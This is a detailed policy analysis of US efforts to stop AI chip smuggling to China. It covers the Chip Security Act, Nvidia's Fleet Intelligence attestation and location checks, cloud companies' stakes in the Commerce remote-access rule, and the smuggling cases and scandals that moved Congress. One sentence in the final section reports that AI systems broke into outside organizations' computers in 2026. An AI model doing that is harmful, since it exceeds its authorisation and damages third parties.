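The November rule did not add India or any EU member to its license list, so it did not force their governments to make the same choice. In January 2025 the European Commission objected that the Biden administration's diffusion rule limited how many chips some member states could buy, and said that the EU was an economic opportunity for the United States, "not a security risk". Tracking raises a separate concern for governments that want control over their own computing. Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence software, which the company will require some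 foreign cloud providers to use, sends readings from their servers to a cloud service that Nvidia runs (TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026)). A European government might accept a location check and still object to an American company holding the data. TecnoAndroid raises practical questions about verification for European providers, but these are companies' concerns, not a government's position.

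### Whether buyers would leave

Opponents of a mandate argue that foreign governments will distrust tracked chips and buy from someone else, most likely Huawei. Transformer calls this a possible self-defeating prophecy, since the Trump administration wants the world to rely on American AI hardware. Supporters usually reply that no rival can supply comparable chips in volume, and that honest buyers benefit if they can prove where their chips are.

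Chinese companies have had the strongest reasons to stop buying from Nvidia. Their regulator told them that its chips might contain backdoors, and domestic suppliers were eager to replace it. They kept trying to buy its chips anyway. By the end of October 2026, an eight-chip H200 server cost more than 6 million yuan (about $900,000) on the mainland's unofficial market, around three times its price a year earlier, according to CNA. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had also ordered more than 3 million RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards, a weaker Nvidia product that American rules allow, at a combined list price above $35 billion. Beijing could still block these orders, but they suggest that suspicion of American hardware doesn't drive buyers away by itself. In China, the harm to American chipmakers came from government restrictions. The risk to them elsewhere is therefore mainly that other governments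 will restrict imports, and neither Singapore nor Malaysia has threatened to.

Sales show no sign that buyers outside China are leaving Nvidia, but they are limited evidence of how those buyers would respond to a tracking requirement. Nvidia's revenue in the quarter that ended in October 2026 was $115.8 billion, up 103 percent in a year, although foreign buyers had known since May 2025 that Congress might require tracking. When a company can sell nearly every advanced chip it makes, another customer replaces any that leaves, and total revenue hardly changes. None of these buyers has yet had to buy a chip under an American location mandate.

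Buyers who wanted to avoid such a mandate would have few alternatives. AMD's chips would be subject to the same law as Nvidia's. Huawei remains behind in quality and scale, and Chinese companies still want Nvidia's H200s, which is why stacks of them are in Hong Kong. Buyers may have more choice later, since Chinese manufacturers are expanding, and a government would not need to be as desperate to buy untracked Huawei chips in 2029 as it would today. The argument about lost trust is therefore weak for the next few years but could become stronger, depending mostly on how quickly Huawei can increase production.

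The claim that proof of compliance is rewarded also has only partial support. The Gulf deals are the kind of exchange that supporters of location verification predict, but Southeast Asia is a less encouraging example. According to The Straits Times, the November rule exempts American cloud companies such as Microsoft and Amazon in Singapore, while local operators need licenses. A Singaporean company could let inspectors check every rack and still face more paperwork than an American competitor. Until Washington rewards such a company for its openness, the promised benefit of being tracked depends on the buyer's country.

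## Nvidia and the chip industry: from refusal to required location checks

Nvidia makes most of the chips that a mandate would cover. In May 2025 its chief executive, Jensen Huang, denied that anyone was diverting them. On 30 November 2026 the company announced that some foreign cloud providers would have to use its software to show where their chips are. Nvidia has therefore accepted location checks in principle, but it sets the terms, can change them, and has published few of them.

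### Nvidia's position from May 2025 to December 2026

In the same month that Senator Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act, Huang said there was no evidence of diversion. According to Hendrix's transcript of the Senate hearing on 3 December 2026, Senator Warren called this a lie, because the New York Times had already reported chip smuggling on its front page. Whether Huang lied depends on what he knew, which the committee is still trying to find out. But his denial was at least a poor account of the public evidence, since CNAS had described the smuggling in 2023.

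In August 2025, soon after China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over possible backdoors in the H20, the company's chief security officer, David Reber Jr., replied in *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, PC Gamer reported. He argued that a control built into a chip is a permanent flaw, because the owner can't remove it and hackers will look for it. He compared building in a kill switch to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the customer's parking brake.

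Reber objected specifically to hardware that could disable a chip without its owner's consent, not to chip tracking as a whole. He contrasted it with optional software that the user controls, such as the feature that finds a lost phone. The sponsors of the Chip Security Act were by then adding a clause stating that the bill did not require kill switches, so the two sides were closer than the title of his post suggests.

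In December 2025 Nvidia announced software of the kind Reber had accepted, describing it as an optional service that data center operators would install themselves to spot overheating, wasted power and failing parts. In its post, the company repeated that its chips had no "hardware tracking technology" and did not mention smuggling. But it had confirmed to journalists that the software could indicate which country a chip was in, and it had already demonstrated this in private, according to Wccftech. Tom's Hardware pointed out that optional software might do little to stop smugglers. In May 2026 Nvidia released the software to all its data center customers as Fleet Intelligence, again without mentioning smuggling in the release post.

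Early that October, Nvidia was still playing down chip diversion. According to the news site Infobae, the company told MIT Technology Review that the authorities and the press had found only an insignificant amount compared with the computing power China already has.

Eight weeks later, under the heading "Technology to Combat Smuggling and Diversion", Nvidia said it would require Fleet Intelligence for "non-US Neocloud providers" so that they could verify their chips' identity and location during BIS audits. On 1 December, House members questioned Huang in private for more than 11 hours. Two days later he told the Senate Banking Committee, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). In his prepared testimony, he wrote that until recently he had not seen the company's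 place in geopolitics clearly enough (Huang, 2026, *Statement of Jensen Huang*).

Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’* that Bloomberg's reporters called the new measures a shift from Nvidia's past opposition to tighter controls. Nvidia had offered the same software for months, but the politics had changed a great deal. Huang had resigned and returned within two weeks because of the Megaspeed scandal, and the announcement came the day before Congress began questioning him.

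### What Fleet Intelligence can show

Fleet Intelligence consists of a small program on each server, called an agent, and a cloud service that Nvidia runs. Nvidia says the agent reads each chip's temperature, power use, activity and errors and sends this data to the service, which displays all the operator's chips on one dashboard. The agent can't change a server's settings. Nvidia has published the agent's source code, so customers can check what it collects.

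Attestation, which verifies a chip's identity, is the function most useful against smuggling. The chip measures its own firmware and settings and signs the result with a credential that traces back to Nvidia. Nvidia's service checks the signature, compares the measurements with reference values that the company created when it built the firmware, and returns a pass or a fail. The check runs daily or whenever the operator requests it. A pass shows that the measurements came from a genuine Nvidia chip with unaltered firmware. The dummy servers that defendants in one US smuggling case allegedly showed to inspectors would fail this test.

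As of the May release, attestation worked only on Nvidia's two newest chip generations, Blackwell and Vera Rubin. The older H100 and H200 could report their temperature and errors but could not provide signed proof of their identity. Nvidia has since added monitoring for even older chips, such as the A100.

It is much less clear how the software establishes where a chip is. Each server belongs to a "compute zone", which represents a region or data center. According to *Grouping and Tagging*, a page of Nvidia's user guide, zones have a location and customers may use the groupings as they see fit. Nvidia's installation instructions have the operator supply the zone when enrolling a server. If the software had no other source for the location, an auditor would be relying on the operator's word. In that case, an operator could enroll a server in Shanghai under a zone named for Johor, in Malaysia,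 and the dashboard would place it in Johor. The server would still pass attestation, because its chips are genuine and unaltered.

A ping could expose this trick, because the reply from Shanghai would take too long. Early reports suggested that Nvidia planned such a check. Briefly's *Nvidia developing new service to track GPU health, location*, which summarizes other outlets' reporting, describes an optional feature that would verify location by comparing chips' response times with expected values. But Nvidia described no such check when it released the software in May, and its *Release Notes* list none among the new features up to version 1.6. The company may have built one without publicizing it. Until it explains its method, outsiders can't tell whether Fleet Intelligence measures a chip's location or just records the location the operator entered.

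Version 1.5 added inventory reports that Nvidia's service signs digitally. The signature lets a BIS auditor confirm that nobody has altered the report since Nvidia produced it, but not that the location in the report is correct.

Nvidia says Fleet Intelligence covers more than 100,000 data center chips, a small number compared with Epoch AI's estimate of how many have been smuggled. Customers who installed it before the announcement did so voluntarily, which a smuggler would have had little reason to do. Coverage will matter more once Nvidia enrolls reluctant customers.

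The November announcement states the requirement in a single sentence and gives no start date. Nvidia has not disclosed how it will enforce the rule or what penalties it will impose, according to TechRadar's *Protecting US national security and advancing US technological leadership are core priorities*. A neocloud could enroll most of its servers and leave out the few it had sold to a smuggler. To catch this, someone would have to compare the enrolled chips with Nvidia's sales records. An enrolled server would stop reporting if the operator sold it, but Nvidia has not explained how long a server can go without reporting before the company asks questions or tells BIS.

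Nvidia also promised to keep visiting customers after delivery. These visits could cover some of the gaps if the company stops relying so heavily on local salespeople to make them.

### Whether the industry can do what the bill asks

Trade associations made most of the industry's public arguments against the Act, starting with a July 2025 letter that asked for a feasibility review before any legislation. *The Chip Security Act*, a rebuttal from CAIS Action Fund, the advocacy arm of the Center for AI Safety, quotes what is probably the same letter. The associations wanted the technology "validated at a global deployment scale" first, and they noted that many data centers are "air-gapped", with no connection to outside networks, and so could not answer a ping.

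The Action Fund replies that this is circular, because nobody can test a system at global scale before deploying it. That is fair up to a point, but the associations could reasonably have asked for a large pilot with published error rates, and the industry still has not produced one. The associations' point about air-gapped sites was valid for the bill as introduced but not for the later drafts, which accept audits.

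In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association went further and called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". This was hard to defend by then, because researchers had tried ping-based checks on the H100, and Nvidia, a member of the association, had announced its own software and confirmed that the software could indicate which country a chip was in. The Action Fund also quotes Nvidia as saying that software-based location verification was "technically feasible to develop". The association may have been thinking of other members, or of the difficulty of running checks reliably across thousands of sites, and "untested" was still partly right at that scale.

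On 12 November 2026, the day Huang resigned, Representative Foster told MIT Technology Review about technical discussions with Nvidia's representatives. He said they had responded to the bill's measures with "yeah, of course we can do this", but never put it in writing. He also said he did not ask why Nvidia wasn't adopting such tools voluntarily. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) recounts the interview.

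Nvidia did not respond to the magazine's request to confirm the account. Foster sponsors the bill and plans a stricter one, so he has an interest in showing that it is practical. It is uncertain what the representatives meant by "this", since the bill also accepts inspections, which anyone can arrange. Still, the account fits what Nvidia had already confirmed in public. It matters mainly because it suggests that Nvidia let its trade association express doubts that its own engineers did not share.

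### Cost, security, customers and market share

Cost is a weak objection because the servers for a ping network are cheap and Nvidia gives Fleet Intelligence away. Most of the remaining burden would fall on honest customers, as staff time. Richard Rudometkin of International Computer Concepts, an American reseller of Nvidia systems with a base in Malaysia, told CRN that vetted customers there already face "an entirely new layer of compliance" because of Commerce's November rule (Martin 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*). Location checks would add some work, but they could also save work if Commerce approved licenses faster for customers who used them. No version of the Act requires Commerce to offer faster approval.

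The security objection is more serious. Reber's August 2025 post relied on the example of the Clipper chip, a 1990s encryption device that gave the US government special access and in which researchers found flaws. The Action Fund answers that a location check reads no customer data and needs no new hardware. It says the check would use the channel that Nvidia's chips already use for attestation, so it would not create a new way to access the chip.

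This answer works well against the charge that a ping is a backdoor, because the owner knows about the ping and can read the code, but it does less to address the general worry about security flaws. Any program that sends data to an outside service needs protection, and Nvidia's release notes list several security fixes to Fleet Intelligence. A central record of where hundreds of thousands of advanced chips are would also attract thieves and foreign intelligence services. But Nvidia is already building such a record, so it can no longer cite this risk against all location checks.

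The Action Fund overstates its case when it claims that the Act "explicitly forbids" kill switches, because the clause it quotes means only that the Act does not require them.

Reber's distinction between forced controls and software that the user controls also seems weaker after the November announcement. A foreign neocloud still installs the agent itself and can inspect the code, but refusing would presumably put its supply of chips at risk, so the software is no longer optional in the sense that made Reber comfortable with it. This is probably unavoidable, because software that an owner can switch off freely won't stop a smuggler.

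The Action Fund makes a good point about privacy and customer trust. Nvidia's monitoring tools collect far more than a location check would, including power use, which can reveal when a customer is training a model. A ping-based mandate could be less intrusive than Fleet Intelligence. A foreign cloud company that objects to such monitoring might prefer a law that required checking only which country its chips were in.

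Customers also weigh trust against access. Rudometkin said his company would implement Fleet Intelligence if "this can help us get approved over there by promising to implement it." He is one reseller with a financial interest in selling Nvidia's products, but Gulf companies made a similar choice.

The Information Technology Industry Council, a trade group for chipmakers and cloud companies, has said that tracking could "make U.S. semiconductor companies less competitive". The Software & Information Industry Association raised similar concerns. The Action Fund replied that the alternative to tracking is broader export restrictions, and Commerce's November rule gives this argument some support. Without a reliable way to tell honest buyers from smugglers, the department required licenses for five whole countries.

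Supporters suspect that the industry also opposes location checks because it makes money from smuggling. The Action Fund cites David Sacks, the White House AI adviser, as saying that companies "turn a blind eye" to smuggling because "it's profitable". A sale to a smuggler's shell company brings in as much money as any other sale, but while demand is this high, losing these customers would hurt Nvidia little. And if diversion were as small as Nvidia says, stopping it would cost the company almost nothing. The objection about market share therefore depends on how many honest customers would leave, and there is little sign so far that they would.

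### Why Nvidia might prefer its own program to a statute

Nvidia fought the GAIN AI Act in 2025, but in November 2026 it did not oppose all legislation. It said it trusted Congress to limit which chips go to countries of concern and how many, and it supported a law to back Commerce's new rules on remote access. However, it presented location checks as its own program.

A private program has the advantage of letting Nvidia choose whom it covers. The November requirement applies to foreign neoclouds, while a statute would cover exports of advanced chips to any kind of buyer, including universities, manufacturers and trading companies. Nvidia can also loosen its own rule if an important customer objects, but only Congress can change a statute.

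A private program also lets Nvidia judge what counts as a problem. Nvidia has promised to share information with the government, but it can decide for itself whether a server that stops responding is broken or a sign of a possible crime. The reporting duty in the House committee's text would remove much of that discretion.

Location checks would also affect Nvidia's legal risk. Huang told the Senate he believed Nvidia had not sold restricted chips to any customer it thought was diverting them, a defense that depends on what the company believed. Regular checks would give Nvidia evidence that could contradict that belief, whether or not a law required them, but a mandatory reporting rule would send that evidence to BIS at once. An honest company might welcome the protection of being able to show that it had checked and reported.

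Nvidia may also hope to influence the eventual rule. The June 2026 version of the Act would have Commerce recommend mechanisms first, and software already running on 100,000 chips would be an obvious candidate. If Commerce accepted it, Nvidia would have to change little. Some lawmakers might also conclude that Nvidia's program made a law unnecessary, though negotiators accepted the Act three days after the announcement.

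Nvidia has reasons to want a statute too. While it acts alone, customers who dislike tracking can go to a competitor that doesn't require it. A law would remove that disadvantage, and Nvidia could tell foreign customers that it had no choice. Huang testified that "no company alone can stop smuggling" and asked for a partnership between industry and government. Commerce could offer a partnership without a new law, but only a legal requirement would bind companies that declined to join.

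### AMD, Intel and chips designed by cloud companies

AMD and Intel have taken no prominent public position on the Chip Security Act. Both belong to the Semiconductor Industry Association, so its letters represent their views to some degree, but a member's private view can differ considerably from the association's, as with Nvidia.

AMD's interests differ from Nvidia's. It sells far fewer AI chips, so it would spread the fixed cost of a location service over fewer sales. It would also be at a disadvantage if Commerce designed its rule around Fleet Intelligence. A rule that accepted audits would suit AMD better, since the cost of an audit depends mainly on how many sites a company sells to. Until a law passes, AMD could win customers who object to Nvidia's requirement. But some of them might be smugglers, and AMD would then face the questions from Congress that Nvidia faces now.

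Intel probably has less at stake because it sells fewer chips powerful enough for the Act to cover. Its On Demand program is more relevant to the bill Foster plans for 2027, which would require a license to operate an advanced chip. Since Intel already sells something similar, the industry would find it harder to call the whole idea untested.

Google and Amazon design their own AI chips, install many of them in their own data centers, and rent out the computing power. The Act would be easier for them to satisfy than for a company that ships servers to outside customers. They could use the certificates that later drafts allow for chips under a company's own secure control, as long as Commerce accepted the certificates.

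## Cloud companies: what they gain and lose from chip rules

Nvidia earns money from a chip no matter who buys it. Its largest customers, cloud companies such as Microsoft, Amazon and Google, can gain when the government restricts who can buy chips, because they compete with Chinese companies for the supply. They also track their own hardware and design some of their own chips, so a location requirement would change little for them. Rules on who may rent a chip matter much more to them, because renting out computing power is their business.

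### What the companies have supported and opposed

In late 2025 Microsoft and Amazon supported the GAIN AI Act, which would have given American buyers first claim on advanced chips. Nvidia opposed it. Microsoft's head of US public policy, Gerry Petrella, publicly called the act "really positive". Officials at Amazon's cloud unit privately told Senate staff that they supported it, according to Mint's *Amazon and Microsoft back effort that would restrict Nvidia's exports to China*. Google and Meta took no position.

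The priority would have covered these companies' data centers worldwide, and the companies would no longer have needed export licenses to send chips to regions such as the Middle East. Mint attributes their support to the license exemption, since both had faced licensing delays. The priority probably mattered less, because tech executives had said they had enough chips in the United States and that electricity was the main limit. Their support is therefore weak evidence that they like export controls, since the act would have tightened the rules on Nvidia's sales while loosening those on the companies' own shipments.

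Earlier in 2025, some cloud companies had sided with Nvidia. The Biden administration's diffusion rule would have let trusted companies place only a small percentage of their AI computing capacity around the world. *US Chip Export Rule Proposes Limits to Thwart Chinese GPUs* (Crouse, 2025) reports that the White House issued the rule despite objections from Nvidia and Oracle. In February, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, asked the Trump administration to ease the limits on friendly countries.

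Cloud companies may have stood to lose business from Chinese customers, among other things. Dylan Patel of the research firm SemiAnalysis said in ChinaTalk's *AI Diffusion Export Controls* that ByteDance was a top customer of Oracle, Google and several other clouds. He thought some of Microsoft's and Oracle's capacity in Malaysia was probably for ByteDance and other clients. This is one analyst's estimate, and it doesn't establish why either company objected.

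Google already tracks the location of its in-house AI chips and others in its data centers for security purposes, according to two people with direct knowledge cited in Reuters' *US lawmaker targets Nvidia chip smuggling to China with new bill* (2025). Google did not respond to Reuters' request for comment. The practice weakens the industry's claim that location checks are untested, but it doesn't show that they would work on owners who want to hide their chips, as a mandate would require.

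The Chip Security Act would probably cover Google's in-house chips, called TPUs, and Amazon's most powerful in-house chips when the companies send them abroad. If Google sold TPUs to a foreign customer that ran them itself, Google could no longer rely on a certificate for chips under its own control and would face much the same duties as Nvidia.

As of 4 December 2026, Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Oracle appear to have made no public statement of their own on the Chip Security Act. The closest thing to one is a letter to Congress from the Information Technology Industry Council (ITI), a trade association whose 80 members include cloud providers. ITI (2025) warned that Chinese chipmakers could market their products as "tracking-free" and asked lawmakers to support the AI Action Plan's study of location verification instead.

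The letter is a poor guide to what the cloud companies want. ITI presents it as its members' collective opinion, not the position of any one company. The letter also criticizes the GAIN AI Act, which Microsoft and Amazon were backing soon afterward. Anthropic, an AI developer that also supported the act, quit ITI in September 2026 in a dispute over chips, according to *Anthropic breaks from major tech group over chips* (Curi, 2026).

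### Where a chip is and who is using it

The Center for Cybersecurity Policy & Law points out that a ping can't show whether a server in Singapore is part of Google's or Microsoft's regional cloud or is being used by a Chinese shell company to train an AI model.

Chinese companies have already rented chips abroad on a large scale. INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up, used about 2,300 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips through a data center in Indonesia, according to Tan (2026), in *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute*. In December 2025 Tencent agreed to pay a Japanese cloud provider $1.2 billion for access to 15,000 Blackwell chips. The chips in both deals could respond correctly to every ping, and an auditor counting the racks would find none missing. Both deals were legal when Tan described them in May 2026.

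Identifying who is using rented chips requires investigating who signed the contract and who ultimately owns the customer. Shell companies can hide the real owner, and a private network can disguise where the customer is connecting from. A customer can also divide a training run among several data centers so that none of its rentals looks large. Metering built into the chip would show how much computing took place but not for whom. The cloud company is usually the only party with the contract, payment records and login history, so rules on renting depend on its cooperation.

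### The Remote Access Security Act and the Commerce rule

For years BIS advised companies that selling computing capacity was outside its rules, because the provider ships nothing to the user. The Remote Access Security Act would give BIS authority over foreigners' remote access to controlled chips. The House passed it on 12 January 2026, according to Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs*. An earlier version passed the House in 2024 but stalled in the Senate.

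As of 4 December the bill was not law, and it was not among the three chip measures negotiators had accepted for the defense bill. But the draft of one of those measures, the AI Overwatch Act, that lawmakers circulated in November would permanently ban Chinese remote access to the most advanced chips, Lau and colleagues reported.

The Remote Access Security Act would give BIS new authority but would not restrict anyone by itself. If BIS used that authority, cloud companies would have to verify that their buyers and end users were either unrestricted or licensed, and could face civil or criminal penalties if they didn't. The trade association asked for a more precisely drafted bill but did not reject the idea outright. In June 2026, Representatives Gottheimer and Moolenaar, both original cosponsors of the Chip Security Act, proposed a much milder bill, the Cloud Security Act. It would let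 providers voluntarily report suspected misuse to Commerce, according to *US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole* (2026).

Commerce issued its own rule without waiting for Congress. Since 19 November 2026, it has required a license to supply chips to an overseas data center that gives a significant amount of computing power to companies from China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo. BIS set the threshold at 12 million units of "total processing performance", its measure of a chip's computing power. That is about 750 H100s or H200s, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). INF Tech's rental in Indonesia was at least three times the threshold, since a Blackwell is faster than an H100.

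Suppose a Malaysian operator buys 4,000 H200s and plans to rent 1,000 of them to a Chinese company that trains AI models. The rental comes to about 16 million units of computing power, so the seller would need a license that covers this use. Moving 400 of the rented chips to a connected site in Jakarta would not avoid the requirement, because BIS adds up computing power across linked data centers. Renting to the Chinese company's Singapore subsidiary would not avoid it either, because the rule is based on the customer's ultimate parent. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that if the operator first rented the chips to a Malaysian bank and later switched to the Chinese company, the switch would need a license. The main exception is for systems that only rank or recommend products or content, such as those of online retailers.

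Operators that already had such tenants must get a license within 90 days (by 17 February 2027) or "face future export restrictions", according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). Chinese customers have reserved much of the capacity in Southeast Asia for five to seven years, so this deadline could break contracts that have years to run.

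Chipmakers and cloud companies have similar interests on this subject. Nvidia warned in July 2026 that limits on remote access could have "a material impact on our business", according to The Standard.

The rule's legal basis is uncertain. BIS had urged Congress to pass the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it thought it lacked the power to regulate computing services, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). The rule also seems to leave out data centers in the United States, since selling chips to an American company at home is not an export. Tan expected restricting only foreign sites to lead Chinese companies to consider renting in the United States. If so, American clouds could win some of the business that Malaysian operators lose, at least until Congress gives BIS authority over domestic rentals too.

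### How the rules treat large clouds, neoclouds and foreign rivals

The Commerce rule exempts American companies and their subsidiaries from its license requirement for Singapore, Malaysia and three other countries, as long as the supplier sends BIS monthly reports with detailed product information. The exemption is valuable to the American hyperscalers, which are investing more than $21 billion in AI infrastructure across Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand.

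The rule also requires licenses for the United Arab Emirates, except for deals that involve only preapproved entities, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). Preapproval helps companies that already have a relationship with Washington.

These exemptions depend more on a company's nationality than on its size. An American neocloud with a site in Malaysia gets the same treatment as Microsoft. Location rules also tend to differ by nationality, since the certificates in drafts of the Chip Security Act are for American companies and Nvidia's tracking requirement is for foreign neoclouds.

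Small providers also pay more per chip to comply, because lawyers, customer checks and record-keeping cost a provider with one data center nearly as much as one with five. A small provider may depend on one or two tenants. If the main one is Chinese and BIS refuses a license, the provider might not survive, while a hyperscaler would lose one customer among thousands.

But the limits on renting to Chinese companies have no exception for American operators, and the way they count chips could burden the largest operators most. Hyperscalers connect their data centers to share work and copy data. BIS could treat those sites as linked and add up all the chips that Chinese customers rent across them. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) advises companies with several sites to consider separating the computing power that serves these customers from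 the rest. A neocloud that rents 500 H100s to a Chinese company from its only building would stay below the threshold without changing anything.

Foreign operators could also avoid the vetting by using Chinese chips. Tan thinks higher compliance costs may lead some of them to switch, though Chinese suppliers currently have few AI chips to export. If they did, American cloud companies would face competitors in Southeast Asia that could accept any customer.

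### Privacy, secrecy and liability

Cloud providers generally say they do not monitor what customers run, partly to protect their privacy, although they have the technical means. Commerce's exception for recommendation systems makes that promise harder to keep. It applies only if the customer uses the system exclusively for ranking or suggesting things, so a provider must either take the customer's word for this or look at what the customer is running. A location check reads no customer data, so on privacy alone a cloud company should prefer it to a duty to investigate customers.

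Cloud companies also worry about keeping details of their data centers secret, because a record of how many chips a company has at each site would give competitors information about its plans. BIS already gets some of this data for the five countries from the monthly reports, and a tracking mandate could extend the collection to every country.

Large fleets would also produce many false alarms. If a hyperscaler had 500,000 covered chips abroad and one in a thousand failed to respond each week because of repairs or network faults, it would have 500 chips to account for every week. Under the House committee's version of the Chip Security Act, it would have to report any that it could not account for in a reasonable time.

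Liability is probably the largest burden on cloud companies. Commerce's rule applies to whoever possesses the chips, even an operator that had no part in importing them. If a data center can't or won't provide enough information about its customers, BIS presumes that the exporter knows of a violation. Chipmakers will therefore press cloud companies for their customers' names before shipping the chips.

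BIS also claims that some past rentals were illegal. It says that a license has been required since 2023 if a Chinese company was to be the main remote user of the exported chips, meaning that it took more than half of a data center's computing power, and that companies that broke this requirement should report themselves. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) notes that the 2023 rule never expressly mentioned computing sold as a service, and Morrison Foerster calls the agency's claims about past deals contestable. Still, any company that filled an overseas site with a Chinese tenant in 2024 now has a reason to be careful about what is in its records, including location logs.

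### Allies, opponents and bystanders

The companies have said little about governance features, so most positions in this table are inferred from their interests. Only the first row is based on reported statements.

| Feature or rule | Large American clouds | Neoclouds and foreign clouds |
|---|---|---|
| Priority for American chip buyers | Allies: Microsoft and Amazon backed it, while Google took no position | Foreign clouds lose, since American buyers go first |
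| Location checks by audit or certificate | Bystanders, since they could vouch for their own sites | Divided: an audit costs money but could prove that a site is clean |
| Location checks by ping | Bystanders if false alarms are rare, otherwise mild opponents | Divided, for the same reason |
| Usage reporting by the chip | Opponents, because it could reveal customers' work | Opponents |
| Limits on linking chips | Opponents, because they build and rent out very large clusters | Some might accept limited chips that came without a license |
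| License to operate, or remote disabling | Strong opponents | Strong opponents, probably with their governments' support |
| Checks on who rents | Opponents of broad rules, though they might accept narrow ones | Strong opponents if they depend on Chinese tenants |

Remote disabling would worry cloud companies most because one mistake could affect many customers at once. If a chip's operating license expired by accident, a hospital or bank renting the chip would lose service and hold the cloud company responsible. Cloud companies would therefore have reason to join Nvidia in opposing a bill like the one Representative Foster plans, even if they stayed out of the debate over location checks.

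Cloud companies may soon have to disclose more, at least about rentals. BIS is accepting public comments on the November rule until 19 January 2027, and the largest cloud companies could object to its 12-million threshold and its treatment of linked data centers.

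## Smuggling cases, the Megaspeed scandal and AI accidents: which events moved Congress

By the autumn of 2026 the Chip Security Act had a fairly settled outline, sponsors in both parties, and opponents in the chip industry who wanted it weakened. Then a scandal at Nvidia made the company much harder for members of Congress to defend. Earlier smuggling cases had also helped the bill, though less than its supporters implied, because its sponsors had done much of the drafting before the cases made the news. Also in 2026, AI systems broke into the computers of outside organizations, but Congress mostly looked for remedies other than chip features.

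### How an event helps a bill

Congress can ignore a problem for years and then act on it within weeks. In *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), the political scientist John Kingdon argued that this happens because officials' worries, specialists' proposals and the political mood develop largely separately. In his account, a law becomes likely when someone brings them together during a "policy window", a short period in which action is possible. Windows can open on schedule, as when a program comes up for renewal, or unpredictably, after a disaster or an election. Advocates need a proposal ready before a window opens, because drafting one usually takes longer than public attention lasts.

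Thomas Birkland's *After Disaster* (1997) defines a "focusing event" as one that is sudden and fairly rare, does harm or suggests that worse is coming, and reaches the public and policymakers at about the same time. The Exxon Valdez oil spill of 1989 fits this definition well. Congress had argued over liability for oil spills since the 1970s, and it passed the Oil Pollution Act the year after the spill. Birkland also found that earthquakes did more than hurricanes to move Congress toward new policy, partly because earthquake scientists and engineers had organized to press for it.

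On this theory, a smuggling case should help a chip mandate only if a bill and organized backers already exist. This is hard to test because sponsors will cite any event that suits them, so their statements prove little. A change in the bill's text or timetable, or in the position of someone who had resisted it, would be better evidence.

### DeepSeek, January 2025

DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, released its R1 model on 20 January 2025. R1 performed close to the best American models of its kind, and DeepSeek claimed very low training costs. A week later, Nvidia lost nearly $600 billion in market value in a day, then a record for an American company. DeepSeek said it had trained the model underlying R1 on about 2,000 H800s, chips that Nvidia had designed for China and could legally sell there until October 2023. Some American analysts suspected DeepSeek also had banned chips, while Nvidia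 said DeepSeek had complied with export controls.

Lawmakers responded first to DeepSeek's app. In early February, Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Darin LaHood, a Republican, proposed banning it from government devices. In May, both became original cosponsors of the Chip Security Act. Representative Foster described his plans for a tracking bill that month, and Reuters reported that concern about smuggling had become more urgent since DeepSeek's rise.

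DeepSeek's R1 model probably made lawmakers care more about location checks, though it did not give them the idea. IAPS had published its study of the checks in 2024, and the Biden administration had issued the diffusion rule, with its location condition, a week before R1 came out. Until then, lawmakers could assume that American companies were far enough ahead for some leakage of chips not to matter. The sponsors introduced their bill less than four months after R1, soon enough that DeepSeek was probably one of their reasons. They could act that quickly because researchers had already worked out a method.

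### The $1 billion report, July 2025

On 24 July 2025 the Financial Times reported that at least $1 billion worth of advanced Nvidia chips had reached China in the three months after the Trump administration restricted exports of the H20. At $30,000 to $40,000 a chip, that would be roughly 25,000 to 33,000 chips, or fewer if buyers paid a premium. Nvidia replied that building data centers from smuggled products made no technical or economic sense.

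The report described a much larger trade than any criminal case had by then, but there is little sign that Congress acted because of it. Huizenga's draft substitute, which let exporters choose among several methods, was dated nine days before the report, and the White House had recommended exploring location verification the day before the report. In August Huizenga proposed adding the bill to that year's defense bill, but Congress left it out of the final law.

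One reason may be that Birkland's definition requires a sudden event, and the newspaper was estimating a continuing trade. There was also no defendant or damaged company for a committee to question. The administration, meanwhile, was loosening controls, having just agreed to let Nvidia sell the H20 in China again.

A criminal case alone was not enough to move Congress either. On 8 December 2025, federal prosecutors in Texas announced they had broken up a network that had exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips. Trump said the same day that Nvidia could sell the H200 to China, and that decision got most of the attention. The bill that advanced the next month, Mast's AI Overwatch Act, dealt with the president's power to approve such sales.

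### The Super Micro indictment, March 2026

In March 2026 federal prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro with diverting Nvidia processors to Chinese buyers. They valued the servers in the alleged scheme at about $2.5 billion. They did not charge Super Micro itself. A week later, on 26 March, the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the Chip Security Act. The indictment had given the effort "new urgency", according to Bloomberg Law's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026).

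This is the closest match in time between a smuggling case and a vote on the bill. The bill had been before the House for ten months, and House rules require only a few days' notice before a committee meets to amend a bill, so the committee could have scheduled the vote in response to the indictment. It could equally have planned the meeting weeks before. Either way, the indictment gave members who might have preferred to wait a reason not to vote against a measure on smuggling that week, and none did.

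The indictment seems to have had little effect on what the bill required. Prosecutors said the defendants had deceived inspectors, which was an argument for relying on signed replies from chips instead of visits. The committee still approved a text that could be met through audits alone, as the previous summer's drafts could. The new duty to report chips that an exporter can't account for addresses the kind of failure the prosecutors described, but the committee may have been working on it before the indictment.

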